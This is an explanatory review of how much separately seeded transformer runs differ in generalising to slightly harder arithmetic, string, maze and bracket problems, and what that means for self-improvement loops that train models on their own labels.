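# Run-to-run variation in how transformers generalise to slightly harder problems, and its effect on self-improvement

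## The self-improvement loop and the assumption it rests on

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's language models. After training on easy problems, such as adding numbers with up to sixteen digits, it can often solve slightly harder problems of the same kind, such as adding seventeen-digit numbers. A self-improvement loop uses this ability to train the model on harder problems without anyone supplying the correct answers. The model answers problems slightly harder than any it has trained on, trains on its own answers, and then moves on to even harder problems.

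How well the self-improvement loop works depends partly on chance. Two models trained with the same recipe can do equally well on easy problems but very differently on harder ones, and the loop starts from whichever model training happens to produce. Researchers have studied this mostly in small transformers that do arithmetic, copy and reverse strings, or find paths through mazes, where a short program can check every answer.

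### Models, runs and seeds

A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens (in most of these experiments, single characters) and outputs a probability for each possible next token. For addition, the sequence is a line of text such as "85513+68719=154232". Training adjusts the network's weights, the millions of numbers that determine its output, so that the correct next character becomes more probable. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2025) is the main source for the loop. Its training objective counts only the characters after the equals sign, so the model learns to produce answers and not problems. The paper's standard model has six layers and 14 million weights, which makes it tiny next to a commercial language model. It also lacks a positional encoding, the extra input that gives most transformers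 each token's position in the sequence.

To get an answer from the model, the experimenters give it the line up to the equals sign, append the most probable next character, and repeat until the answer ends. This method, called greedy decoding, involves no randomness, so a model always gives the same answer to the same problem, and any disagreement between two models comes from differences in their weights.

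The score is exact-match accuracy, the share of problems on which every token of the answer is right. This is a strict measure for long answers. If a model got each digit right 99% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get only about 37% of 100-digit answers entirely right (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

A *run* is one complete training of a model. The initial weights and the order of the training examples are random. Both come from a random-number generator, which starts from a number called the *seed*. Reusing a seed reproduces the same draws. A new seed gives a different run of the same recipe. Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, used separate seeds for the initial weights and the data order so that they could vary each independently. In some of Lee and colleagues' experiments, the seed also changes which training problems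 the generator draws.

### Counting difficulty

The loop needs a way to say that one problem is a step harder than another. Lee and colleagues attach a whole number to each problem, and the rule depends on the task:

| Task | What the number counts | Range with correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse addition | digits in the longer operand | 1 to 16 |
| Forward addition | digits in the longer operand | 1 to 10 |
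| Multiplication | digits in the longer operand | up to 5 by 5 |
| Copying or reversing a string | characters in the string | 1 to 10 |
| Maze, longer paths | hops from start to goal | 1 to 9 |
| Maze, larger graphs | nodes in the graph | 10 to 30 |

A higher number does not always mean more work. Multiplying a 6-digit number by a 1-digit number counts as harder than multiplying two 5-digit numbers, although it takes fewer steps on paper, because the model has never seen a 6-digit operand. The mazes are trees of numbered nodes. The model receives a list of which nodes are connected and has to give the shortest path from one node to another.

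Problems within the training range are *in-distribution*, and problems beyond it are *out-of-distribution*. *Length generalisation* is solving problems longer than any in training. *Easy-to-hard generalisation* is the wider term for solving problems that are harder in any way, including larger mazes where the path stays at nine hops.

The two kinds of addition differ only in how the numbers are written. Forward addition uses ordinary notation, with the most significant digit first. Reverse addition writes both operands and the answer backwards, so 85513+68719=154232 becomes 31558+91786=232451. This is much easier for a model that writes its answer from left to right. It starts with 3+9=12, writes 2 and carries 1; then 1+1+1=3; then 5+7=12, and so on. Zhou and colleagues point out that each digit depends on two input digits and one carry. In forward notation, the model must write the leading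 digit first, and a carry from the far right can change that digit, so the amount of input it depends on grows with the length of the numbers.

### One round at a time

Lee and colleagues write M for a model, D for a training set and d for a difficulty. The loop runs as follows.

1. Train a first model, M₀, on a set D₀ of problems with correct answers, none of them harder than d₀.
2. At round r, raise the ceiling to dᵣ and draw new problems xᵢ with difficulty between dᵣ₋₁ and dᵣ.
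3. Let the previous model, Mᵣ₋₁, answer them. Its answers become the labels: Dᵣ = {(xᵢ, Mᵣ₋₁(xᵢ))}.
4. Continue training on everything gathered so far, D₀ to Dᵣ, drawing half of the examples from the newest set. The result is Mᵣ, which labels the next round.

The second entry in that pair is a *self-generated label*, the model's own output, whether or not it is correct. In ordinary supervised training, it would be yᵢ, the correct answer.

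For reverse addition, D₀ holds 2 million correctly answered sums with operands of 1 to 16 digits. The generator picks the lengths uniformly, so short sums are as common as long ones. M₀ trains on them for 10,000 steps of 1,024 examples each, or about five passes through the set.

Round 1 then draws 50,000 sums of length 17. M₀ has never seen a 17-digit number, but it answers all of them, and its answers go into D₁ without filtering or correction. Training resumes for 1,500 steps of 1,024 examples each, about 1.5 million examples in total. Half come from D₁, so each new sum appears about fifteen times, and the other half come from the 2 million correct sums. The resulting model, M₁, labels 50,000 sums of length 18, and the next round begins.

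If M₀ is right on 99% of the 17-digit sums, 500 of the labels in D₁ are wrong. The loop doesn't mark these labels as wrong, so M₁ trains on each of them about fifteen times.

Even so, the loop works on reverse addition. The 14-million-parameter model goes from 16 digits to about 100 with near-perfect accuracy, though the only training labels guaranteed to be correct are those in D₀. (The paper's abstract gives the starting point as 10 digits, but the experiment starts from 16.) The loop also works on copying and reversing strings, going from 10 characters to over 120 after about a hundred rounds. Lee and colleagues did not filter the self-generated labels in any of these three tasks.

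High accuracy on random sums doesn't show that a model has fully learned addition, because long chains of carries are rare in such sums and a model that failed on them would lose little accuracy. Lee and colleagues therefore built a test with at least 500 sums for every length of carry chain. They ran it on models that had started from 10-digit sums and gone through ten rounds, up to self-labelled sums of 19 digits. On reverse addition, accuracy stayed nearly perfect even when a carry ran through 20 digits, which almost never happened in the training data. On forward addition, accuracy fell to 80% for carries that long.

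The unfiltered loop fails on forward addition. When it starts from 10 digits, accuracy begins to drop after a few rounds, as training on wrong labels produces more wrong labels (an *error avalanche*). The loop fails in the same way on multiplication and mazes unless a filter removes wrong labels first.

### Earlier loops

Training a model on its own output is an old idea. *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2023) cites a precedent from 1965. In the classical version, described in the survey *Self-Training* (2022), a classifier learns from a small labelled set, labels the unlabelled examples on which its confidence exceeds a threshold, and trains again on both. The unlabelled examples are usually of the same kind as the labelled ones. The later loops for language models differ mainly in what happens to the model's answers before the next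 round of training.

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) uses known correct answers to select a model's training data. A language model with 6 billion parameters writes out its reasoning for each question, and the experimenters keep only the reasoning that ends in the right answer. They then fine-tune the original model on what they kept and repeat. Where the model fails, they can show it the right answer as a hint and ask for reasoning that leads there. Without the hints, the model learned addition one length at a time, generally doing badly on n-digit sums until it was good at sums with n−1 digits. Lee and colleagues later built this progression into their training schedule on purpose. For the method to work, the starting model must already do better than chance. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, could not get started even on arithmetic.

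Gulcehre and colleagues selected training examples by a score instead of checking them against a correct answer. Their model produced many candidate translations of each sentence, and a second model trained on human preferences rated them. Only candidates above a threshold went into the next round of fine-tuning, and the threshold then rose. They kept the original human translations in the training data so that the model would not drift away from them. D₀ serves the same purpose in the addition loop.

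The closest precedent is the addition loop in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning is a Policy Improvement Operator* (Zhang and Parkes, 2023). After a first phase of training with correct labels, the model gets neither correct answers nor outside scores. It can add either by giving the answer at once or by writing out one step of the schoolbook method, which turns an N-digit problem into one with N−1 digits. The written-out method generalises to longer numbers far better, so the model uses it to solve longer problems and then trains to give the same answers at once. Zhang and Parkes also discard an answer if the model gets different results for a+b and b+a.

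Their largest run started from 6-digit sums and produced a model that could add 29-digit numbers with at least 98% accuracy. A smaller model went from 8 digits to 24. A second run of the large model, a control experiment, switched to its own labels after 5 digits and reached 21. Lee and colleagues give the result as 6 to 24 digits, which matches none of the three. The gap between 29 and 21 digits for the same size of model may reflect run-to-run variation, but two runs with different starting points are not enough to measure it.

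Lee and colleagues' unfiltered loop also drops the slow method and the consistency check. The model answers directly, and every answer becomes training data.

### One step beyond the training data

Because nothing checks the labels, the loop's success depends on how accurately Mᵣ₋₁ solves problems of difficulty dᵣ, one step harder than any it has trained on. Lee and colleagues list among their limitations the fundamental assumption that the model can already cope with slightly harder tasks than those in its training data. They also assume a supply of new problems sorted by difficulty. Providing these is trivial for sums, but they call it an open question for mathematics at large and for ordinary language.

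*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proves that the step can be repeated in one restricted case. It analyses a single-layer transformer on state-tracking problems, in which a sequence of moves acts on a starting state and the model must work out the final state, such as where an object ends up after a series of shuffles. The model writes down every intermediate state. For shuffles, ordinary training carries over only to problems longer by some constant factor, but that is enough for a loop. A model that trains on its own solutions of length 2ᵏ can solve problems of length 2ᵏ⁺¹, so the solvable length doubles at each stage, and the number of stages grows only with the logarithm of the target length. Lee and colleagues' loop inspired the theorem, but the theorem does not cover the six-layer models they trained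 on addition.

In other cases the assumption fails. When Lee and colleagues trained on multiplication without written intermediate steps, the model did so poorly on longer numbers that no loop could start. With the steps written out, it could handle numbers slightly longer than those in its training data. In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) report a failure on addition too. They trained transformers of almost the same size, 14.2 million parameters, on forward addition with 3 to 7 digits and then let them label longer sums directly. Lengthening the sums by two digits each round brought little or no improvement. The range did grow under the same schedule when the model added shorter blocks of digits and the experimenters joined its answers into a label for the whole sum. Lee and colleagues' loop on forward addition also deteriorated without a filter, so the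 success on reverse addition is due in large part to the format, which makes the next step unusually easy to get right.

Even though every run of a recipe uses the same format, runs differ in their ability to generalise to slightly harder problems. Lee and colleagues write that this ability can "vary significantly across different training instances". They mention this only briefly, as a reason to compare the answers of several separately trained models before trusting a label. They cite Zhou and colleagues, who found that length generalisation in addition was fragile even with the reversed format and traced the fragility to the starting weights and the order of the data. The unfiltered loop relies on a single run, since M₀ generates the labels for round 1 and every later model trains on them.

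## How much runs trained in the same way differ on harder problems

The model that starts an unfiltered loop only has to take one short step, such as from 16-digit sums to 17-digit ones. The best-known measurements of how much runs differ cover a much longer step, from 40 digits to 100. A wide spread at 100 digits would do the loop little harm if every run could handle sums one digit longer than those it trained on. Evidence on short steps is therefore more important, although there is less of it.

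### One step past the training range

Lee and colleagues trained five models with different seeds to multiply numbers of up to five digits, then tested them on larger numbers. To multiply an m-digit number by an n-digit number, a model writes out n partial products with running totals, and then the answer. A 5-by-6 problem takes one more partial product than any problem in training. On 5-by-6 problems, the five models averaged 31%, with a high standard deviation between them.

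The high standard deviation suggests that the 31% average comes from one or two of the five models being right on most problems and the rest on almost none, rather than from all five being right about a third of the time. If so, the quality of the first self-generated labels depends heavily on the seed.

Because a new seed can also change the training problems, Lee and colleagues repeated the comparison with identical training data and changed only the training seed. The models still differed widely, so the choice of problems can't be the only cause. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the initial weights from that of the data order.

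The loop begins with 6-by-1 and 1-by-6 problems and lengthens the shorter operand over several rounds, so the model has already trained on some 6-digit operands by the time it reaches 5-by-6. The 31% is the starting models' accuracy on 5-by-6 problems, which the loop would give only to a later model.

Reverse addition gives a narrower spread. Lee and colleagues trained ten models with different seeds on sums of up to 10 digits and tested them on 11 digits, where some scored above 98% and some below. They chose 98% as a dividing line for a later experiment, so it may not mark a natural gap between good and bad runs. Small differences near 100% still matter in a self-improvement loop, because a model that labels 50,000 sums in a round gets 1,000 wrong at 98% accuracy but only 50 wrong at 99.9%.

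Adding one digit can make runs differ slightly on one task and widely on another. The number of extra digits is therefore a poor guide to how much runs will differ unless the task and format stay the same.

### From 16 digits to 32

Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation by Association*, trained six-layer transformers on reverse addition with up to 16 digits and tested them on longer sums. Models trained on addition alone did badly beyond 16 digits. The experimenters then mixed in two helper tasks with up to 32 digits: adding each pair of digits without carrying, and identifying where the carries occur. With this mixture, some models could add numbers of up to about 32 digits, although the addition problems in their training still had no more than 16.

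Other models trained in the same way gained much less. Cai and colleagues trained five models on the same dataset for each combination of tasks, so they attribute the differences entirely to the initial weights. They found similar variation in models trained to manipulate strings alongside longer, related string tasks, and in models trained to search mazes.

The helper tasks make this an easier test than a plain jump from 16 digits to 32, because the model has already processed 32-digit inputs. But seeing longer inputs was not enough by itself, since addition did not improve beyond 16 digits when the longer helper task was only to copy the first number. The main experiments used rotary positional encoding, which represents the distance between tokens by rotating the vectors that the model compares. The helper tasks helped much less when the model had no positional encoding.

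The runs trained on addition alone all did badly on long sums, so a small spread between runs is reassuring only when their accuracy is also high.

### From 40 digits to 100

Zhou and colleagues gave the first full account of run-to-run variation in length generalisation. They trained transformers with 25 million weights on 30 million sums of 1 to 40 digits, and tested them on 1,000 sums at each length up to 100. They combined the reversed format with three techniques for finding the right digits in a long sum.

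The first device, *index hints*, marks digits of the same place value with the same letter. In ordinary digit order, 42+39=81 becomes a4b2+a3b9=a8b1, so the model can find the two digits it needs by looking for the same letter. Each training example uses a consecutive stretch of hints from an ordered set of 102 symbols, starting at a random point, so short sums give the model practice with all the symbols that long sums require.

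The second device is a positional encoding called FIRE. When a transformer produces a token, it assigns a score to each earlier token to decide how much to draw on it. FIRE adds a learned bias to the score between position i and an earlier position j:

b(i, j) = f( log(c(i − j) + 1) / log(c·max(L, i) + 1) )

Here f is a small neural network, and c and L are learned positive numbers. Because i − j is never larger than max(L, i), the fraction stays between 0 and 1 however long the sum is. The third device numbers the positions in training examples with random increasing numbers from a wide range, so that training includes the high position numbers found in longer sums.

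Zhou and colleagues trained ten models with this recipe. They kept the order of the training data fixed and changed only the initial weights. After 10,000 of the 50,000 training steps, all ten had a training loss close to zero and were perfect on sums of the lengths they had trained on. On 100-digit sums, the best run was more than 98% accurate, while two runs had accuracy near zero.

Exact-match scoring makes some of the differences look larger than they are. In the eight other runs, more than 90% of the wrong answers had just one wrong digit. If errors on different digits were independent, a model that got 98% of 100-digit answers right would get about 0.02% of digits wrong, and one that got 50% right would get about 0.7% wrong. Both would add nearly every digit correctly. The difference still matters for self-improvement, because a loop trains on whole answers and a label with one wrong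 digit is still wrong. Exact-match scoring also doesn't explain the two runs near zero.

Zhou and colleagues note that Anil and colleagues (2022) had already seen models with similar accuracy in training behave differently on longer parity problems, which ask whether a string holds an even or odd number of ones. Those models were trained with different settings, and all did poorly on the longer strings. The addition runs differed only in their seeds, yet ranged from almost complete failure to almost complete success.

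The variation between runs also persisted under most changes to the model and its training. It appeared with three other ways of handling position, including no positional encoding. Runs of a model with 268 million weights did not vary noticeably less than runs of the one with 25 million. Stronger weight decay, which keeps the weights small during training, made success slightly more likely but still not reliable. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, gave no clear benefit at a rate of 10% and did serious harm at 20%.

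The range of training lengths had a much larger effect on how far the models generalised. In the best of Zhou and colleagues' five runs, models trained on up to 20 digits generalised to 25, those trained on up to 30 generalised to 45, and those trained on up to 40 generalised to 100. Models trained on up to 10 digits did not generalise to longer numbers at all. Lee and colleagues' addition models, which used a different format and no positional encoding, did generalise from 10 digits to 11. The training setup therefore largely determines how far a good run can generalise, and the seed affects whether a particular run reaches that length.

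### Initial weights and the order of the data

The ten addition runs show that initial weights alone can make the difference between a good run and a bad one, since the data order was fixed. To test the effect of data order, Zhou and colleagues took three sets of initial weights and trained each with the same five data orders, which gave 15 models. Among models with the same initial weights, performance on long sums varied a great deal between data orders.

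Some of the initial weights appeared to do well whatever the order of the data. Zhou and colleagues compare them to a "lucky weight ticket", after the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large network contains a small subnetwork that can do as well as the whole. If some initial weights do work well with any data order, an experimenter could look for them once and reuse them.

Three sets of initial weights are too few to establish this. Suppose every run had a 70% chance of success, whatever its initial weights. A given set of weights would then succeed with all five data orders 17% of the time (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17), and at least one of three sets would do so 42% of the time. A set of weights could therefore easily look lucky by chance. A convincing test would be to train the apparently lucky weights with many new data orders.

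Later work has mostly extended the finding rather than explained it. Cai and colleagues showed that initial weights also matter on other kinds of task and at a shorter distance from the training problems. Lee and colleagues found large differences between runs on multiplication problems just one digit longer than those in training. Neither experiment pairs each set of initial weights with each data order, so the grid of 15 addition models remains the most direct evidence on how the two combine.

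### Accuracy that changes during training

A single run's accuracy on harder problems can change a lot during training. Cai and colleagues tracked addition accuracy throughout training in the models with the two carry-related helper tasks. On sums of 1 to 16 digits, accuracy rose quickly and then stayed high. On sums of 17 to 32 digits it kept fluctuating widely, and above 32 digits it stayed low.

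Zhou and colleagues saw the same thing when testing further beyond the training lengths. With the FIRE position encoding, accuracy on 90-digit sums fluctuated but generally rose during training. It was less stable with the other encodings. In some runs, it rose suddenly, long after accuracy on 30-digit sums had levelled off.

Part of the difference between two finished runs may therefore depend on when training stopped. A run that does badly at step 50,000 might have done well a few thousand steps earlier. Averaging each run's accuracy over several late checkpoints (saved copies of the model) would help to separate these fluctuations from lasting differences between runs.

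The loop is exposed to both kinds of variation, because M₀ is a single checkpoint of a single run.

### Why training loss doesn't identify the good runs

Training minimises a loss, which measures how little probability the model gives to the correct tokens. For a model with weights θ, it is

L(θ) = −average over (x, y) in D₀ of Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁; θ)

where x is a problem, y is its correct answer and yₜ is the answer's t-th token. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, every x in this average has at most 40 digits. Consider one model that adds numbers of any length correctly, and another that adds correctly up to 40 digits and then stops writing. If both give the correct tokens a probability close to 1 throughout the training range, both have a loss close to zero. Nothing in the formula depends on what they do with a 41st digit.

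Testing on new sums of 1 to 40 digits doesn't help tell the runs apart either, because all ten of Zhou and colleagues' runs passed. This test shows whether a model has merely memorised its training examples. The researchers contrast their result with earlier work that treated loss within the training distribution as a reliable predictor of performance outside it.

The same reasoning helps explain why accuracy on long sums can drift late in training. Once the loss is near zero, the training examples do little to push the weights towards values that also work on longer sums. Small further updates can then change the model's answers on those sums without changing its answers on sums of the training lengths.

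An experimenter needs some information about the harder problems to choose the run that does best on them. For addition this is easy to get, since a short program can supply the correct answers. But a self-improvement loop is meant for problems whose answers no one has, so the experimenter can't choose a starting model in the most direct way, by checking each run's answers to harder problems.

### Other reasoning tasks

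Valle and Reid (2026) show in *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers* that the spread also occurs outside arithmetic. They trained models with about a million weights on strings of nested brackets. Each string describes a family tree, in which a pair of brackets is the parent of the pairs directly inside it. One task is to give the path to the most deeply nested pair, and the other is to find the largest group of siblings that have no children.

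In their first experiment, each model trained on strings with a single length and a single depth or group size. Ten runs of each recipe, which differed in both initial weights and training data, gave these accuracies (in per cent, as mean ± standard deviation between runs):

| Task | Bracket pairs in training | Same kind of string | Other lengths | Other depths or group sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
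| Deepest path | 32 | 99.8 ± 0.5 | 34.9 ± 13.5 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Deepest path | 64 | 99.8 ± 0.4 | 4.4 ± 4.7 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Deepest path | 128 | 98.4 ± 1.8 | 1.8 ± 1.4 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Largest group | 32 | 99.7 ± 0.4 | 62.6 ± 28.2 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Largest group | 64 | 99.8 ± 0.3 | 91.1 ± 10.3 | 0.2 ± 0.5 |
| Largest group | 128 | 99.7 ± 0.4 | 50.1 ± 7.4 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |

The runs score almost identically on the kind of string they trained on, where nearly all answers are right, and on new depths and group sizes, where nearly all are wrong. They differ most on new lengths, where success is possible but not assured. This is partly because the mean limits how much scores can vary. If scores range from 0 to 100 with mean μ, their standard deviation can't exceed √(μ(100 − μ)), which is 50 when μ is 50 and falls to zero as μ approaches 0 or 100. But the mean alone doesn't determine the standard deviation.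 Two of the rows have means of 50.1 and 62.6 on new lengths, with standard deviations of 7.4 and 28.2 respectively.

Runs can also differ widely on problems no harder than those in training. In another experiment, Valle and Reid left alternate depths out of the training data and tested the models on some of the missing ones. As in the multiplication experiment, the models had learned to write out their working. Ten runs of one version averaged 64.6%, with a standard deviation of 38.7 points. The largest possible standard deviation for that mean is about 48, which would require every run to score either 0 or 100, so many of the runs must have been close to one extreme or the other. When Valle and Reid randomly removed 15% of the steps from the worked examples in training, the average rose to 99.1% and the standard deviation fell to 0.3 points.

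Valle and Reid warn that their models work close to the limit of their capacity and sometimes alternate between total failure and perfect success. They also tuned training settings such as the learning rate on only the first seed of each recipe. Those settings may have suited the other nine seeds less well, which could have widened the spread.

Runs that differ only in their seed can vary in how much they benefit from extra computation, as well as in accuracy. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) examines transformers that pass their input through the same layers repeatedly, so that an experimenter can allow more passes for harder problems. The experimenters trained a model with five passes from five seeds, using a standard random initialisation. One run improved with extra passes and remained stable. Three others improved to varying degrees but then got worse as the number of passes increased.

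### What best-of-ten results leave out

Zhou and colleagues' main result, more than 98% accuracy on 100-digit sums, comes from the best of ten runs. Reporting the best run is a fair way to show that a transformer can learn to add numbers this long, but it gives little information about how often training succeeds. If a share p of a recipe's runs succeed, the chance that at least one of n runs succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.2 and n = 10, this is 89%, so a recipe that fails four times out of five would usually still produce a high best score.

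Reporting the best of ten runs also makes methods harder to compare. Zhou and colleagues set their best-of-ten curve beside published results from three earlier papers. The best of many runs tends to beat the best of a few, even when the methods are equally good. However, Zhou and colleagues do report the spread in the abstract and plot all ten FIRE runs in the main text.

For a loop that starts from a single model, the share of runs that succeed is more informative than the best result. Existing experiments measure this share only roughly. Two of the ten FIRE runs ended near zero on 100-digit sums, which gives an exact 95% confidence interval of 3% to 56% for the true failure rate. The multiplication experiment and each of Cai and colleagues' comparisons have only five runs.

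Recent work still reports results selectively. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) trained models to write out their working on three tasks: parity, evaluating logical formulas, and S5 permutation, in which the model follows five objects through a series of swaps. For each task and format, they trained seven seeds across three training settings and based their results on the best three, using the best checkpoint from each. They made these choices using correctly labelled problems of up to twice the training length, which a self-improvement loop lacks.

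Kraus and colleagues set out to compare ways of writing out the working, and they explain how they selected the runs. On S5 permutation, the best format labels each swap with a unique marker and records only the objects that change places. The selected models with this format generalised well to longer sequences after training on up to 30 swaps, but only one seed generalised after training on up to 50. They describe the task as more sensitive to the seed than the other two, and suspect that the models needed more training.

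*Attending to Memory Writes Reduces Seed Variability in Recurrent Length Generalization* (2026) instead aims to reduce the spread between seeds. It keeps results for every seed, with validation problems of length 40 and further tests at length 80. It also distinguishes new seeds from repeat runs of an old seed that only add measurements. These repeats can show more about how one model learns, but they don't increase the number of independent runs.

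## Why runs split into successes and failures

Five or ten runs can show that results vary, but not how they are distributed. The wide spread among the five multiplication models, for instance, only suggested a mixture of good models and useless ones, and confirming such a split takes far more runs of the same recipe. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of small transformers on addition and counting. At many model sizes the results were *bimodal*, meaning that their distribution had two separate peaks, one for runs that generalised well to longer problems and one for runs that generalised poorly.

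### Hundreds of runs at each size

For addition, Zhao and colleagues used the same reversed format and index hints as Zhou and colleagues. They trained models on sums of 1 to 35 digits and tested them on 64,000 sums of 40 digits. They trained models with 200 different seeds at every model size, and each seed set both the initial weights and the order of the training data.

They varied model size in two ways. In one series, every model had six layers, and the width varied from 1 to 12 attention heads per layer. (Each attention head computes its own weighting of the earlier tokens, so a layer with more heads can combine information from more places.) In the other series, every model had eight heads per layer, and the depth varied from 1 to 12 layers.

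In the counting task, the model receives two numbers and must write every number from the first to the second, as in "5, 9 >, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9". Training sequences covered up to 30 numbers and test sequences covered 60, with 250 seeds per size. In both tasks, Zhao and colleagues trained every model until it converged on the training lengths.

More runs give a more precise estimate of the failure rate. Two failures in Zhou and colleagues' ten runs were compatible with a true rate from 3% to 56%. Forty failures in 200 runs would narrow that range to about 15% to 26%.

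### Mean, mode and share of successes

When runs form two groups, their average describes few of them. Take an invented example in which every failing run solves 5% of the test problems and every successful run solves 90%, whatever the size of the model. Only the share of successful runs changes with size:

| Model | Successful runs | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
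| Small | 20% | 22% | 34 points | 5% |
| Medium | 40% | 39% | 42 points | 5% |
| Large | 60% | 56% | 42 points | 90% |
| Very large | 80% | 73% | 34 points | 90% |

The medium model's runs average 39%, but none scores within 30 points of that. One standard deviation either side of the mean spans −3% to 81%, which includes impossible scores and excludes every successful run. If the first step of a self-improvement loop split runs in this way, a loop starting from a medium model would get labels that were either 5% or 90% right.

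The *mode* is the most common result. In the table, it rises from 5% for the medium model to 90% for the large model, where successes become the majority. The mean rises by 17 points at every step.

An experimenter who trains one model of each size sees something closer to the mode. With the odds in the table, the four results have a 54% chance of showing a single clean jump from failure to success (15% at the medium model, 23% at the large one and 15% at the very large one). Accuracy has a 39% chance of falling at least once as the model grows. Different experimenters could therefore report a sudden breakthrough at any of three sizes, or an erratic curve, even though the odds of success improve steadily with size.

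Zhao and colleagues found this pattern in their addition models. They counted a run as successful if it solved more than 20% of the 40-digit sums. The mode jumped at a certain width and a certain depth. Over the same sizes, the share of successful runs and their average accuracy both rose gradually, except from two layers to three.

They also plotted the curve each seed would give on its own, using the same seed number at every size. To find the most extreme curves, they used two measures that divide the total change in accuracy by the typical change between neighbouring sizes. *Linearity* calculates the typical change as a root mean square. *Breakthroughness* uses the root median square, which one large jump barely affects, so a curve that is flat apart from one jump scores high. On the counting task, seed 93 gave the sharpest breakthrough and seed 205 the steadiest rise, with the same data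 and settings.

Reusing a seed number across model sizes is standard practice, but Zhao and colleagues point out that it creates no meaningful link between the initial weights of a small model and those of a large one. The curve for seed 93 is therefore a series of separate draws, one for each size, and the seed is not inherently prone to breakthroughs. A conference summary of *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* accordingly warns against judging what models of a given size can do from a single model.

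### The smallest model that can succeed

Models below a certain size fail in every run. None of the smallest addition models generalised to 40 digits. Successful runs appeared when the models reached three layers (with eight heads each) or two heads per layer (with six layers). Zhao and colleagues call this point the *minimum capacity* for the task.

They had also considered the possibility that failing runs would improve gradually until some were clearly better than the rest. To check, they measured how far the distribution of accuracies at each model size was from the distribution at the largest size. They used the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how much of one distribution must move, and how far, to turn it into the other. The distance fell sharply at the minimum capacity and then changed slowly. The group of good runs therefore appeared abruptly, and the share of runs in it then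 grew with model size.

The figure of three layers is less certain because an appendix to the same paper lists two-layer addition models among those with the clearest split. The evidence from the counting task is clearer. One-layer models of every width and seed were close to perfect on 30-number sequences but failed at 60, so extra width didn't make up for the lack of a second layer.

A researcher who trains only a few models can easily overestimate the minimum capacity, because some runs may succeed at sizes well below the size at which most do. If a tenth of runs succeed at some size, a single run will fail 90% of the time, and twenty runs will all fail 12% of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12).

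Growing the model further helps, but the size needed to eliminate the failing group depends on the task. The group disappeared at the greatest widths and depths in the counting task, but was still present in the largest addition models.

Over some range of sizes, a larger model can even be less likely to succeed. When Zhao and colleagues widened four-layer counting models, mean accuracy fell before rising again. It fell because fewer runs succeeded, which for counting meant exceeding 50% accuracy. The successful runs became more accurate with every increase in width. Zhao and colleagues don't explain why wider models failed more often.

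*Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, an earlier workshop paper (Zhao, Saphra and Kakade, 2024), reported that depth affected how likely a run was to succeed, while width improved the average accuracy of successful runs. In the 2026 results for addition, however, both quantities rose with depth and with width.

A larger model can succeed more often without being more consistent between runs. In the table above, the medium and large models have the same standard deviation, although the medium model fails 60% of the time and the large one 40%. These results therefore need not conflict with Zhou and colleagues' finding that a model with 268 million weights varied about as much between runs as one with 25 million. Zhou and colleagues also tested a much longer step, from 40 digits to 100, with too few runs to detect a moderate change in the odds of success.

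### Whether all-or-nothing scoring creates the two groups

Exact-match scoring exaggerates small differences between runs, so it might also be what splits them into two groups. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, raised the objection against a related claim, that language models suddenly acquire new abilities as they grow. Suppose a model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent. Its accuracy on answers of L tokens is then

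accuracy ≈ pᴸ

A smooth rise in p can produce a curve that stays near zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues tested GPT-3 models on arithmetic, the sudden jumps disappeared once they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers. They also found that more than 92% of the sudden abilities other researchers had identified in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language model tests, appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy.

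The same arithmetic applies to runs of a single size. With 40-digit answers, a run that gets 99.9% of digits right gets 96% of answers fully right, and one that gets 99% of digits right gets 67%. At 95% digit accuracy the score is 13%, and at 90% it is 1%. If digit accuracy varied smoothly from run to run over a wide enough range, scores could cluster near 0% and near 100% even without two distinct kinds of run.

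Researchers who believe in sudden abilities had already offered some replies. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), the jumps on three text-generation tasks remained under scores that give partial credit. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports a similar result for two sets of exam questions. Accuracy and two continuous scores all improved sharply once the loss on ordinary text fell below a certain level. One of the continuous scores was the probability that the model gave to the correct option. But these tests compare models of different sizes or at different stages of training, so they don't show whether runs of the same recipe form two groups.

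For that, Zhao and colleagues scored their runs again with a measure that has no pass mark:

error(f, X) = average over x in X of maxᵢ L( f(x₀…xᵢ₋₁), xᵢ )

Here f is the model, X is the set of test problems and L is the loss on token xᵢ. The score is the highest token loss in each problem, averaged over all the problems. The model always receives the correct earlier tokens, so a mistake on one token can't affect the later ones. Small changes in the token losses can only change their maximum slightly. So if the differences between runs were gradual, the differences between their scores should be too.

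The addition runs still formed two groups, and did so again when Zhao and colleagues replaced the highest loss with the lowest probability the model gave to any correct token. A change of scale can create or hide a second peak, but two different scales are less likely to both create one. The evidence from counting is weaker. In two-layer models, about a quarter of runs failed, and these failures formed a broad hump on a long tail of high losses, with no sharp second peak.

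The test answers the objection by showing that the pass mark didn't create the two groups, but it doesn't settle how bad the failing runs are. Zhao and colleagues scored the worst token because errors are rare, and an average over the whole answer would hide them. A model that gets the same single digit wrong in every sum would therefore score poorly, even though most of its digits were right.

### Exam questions

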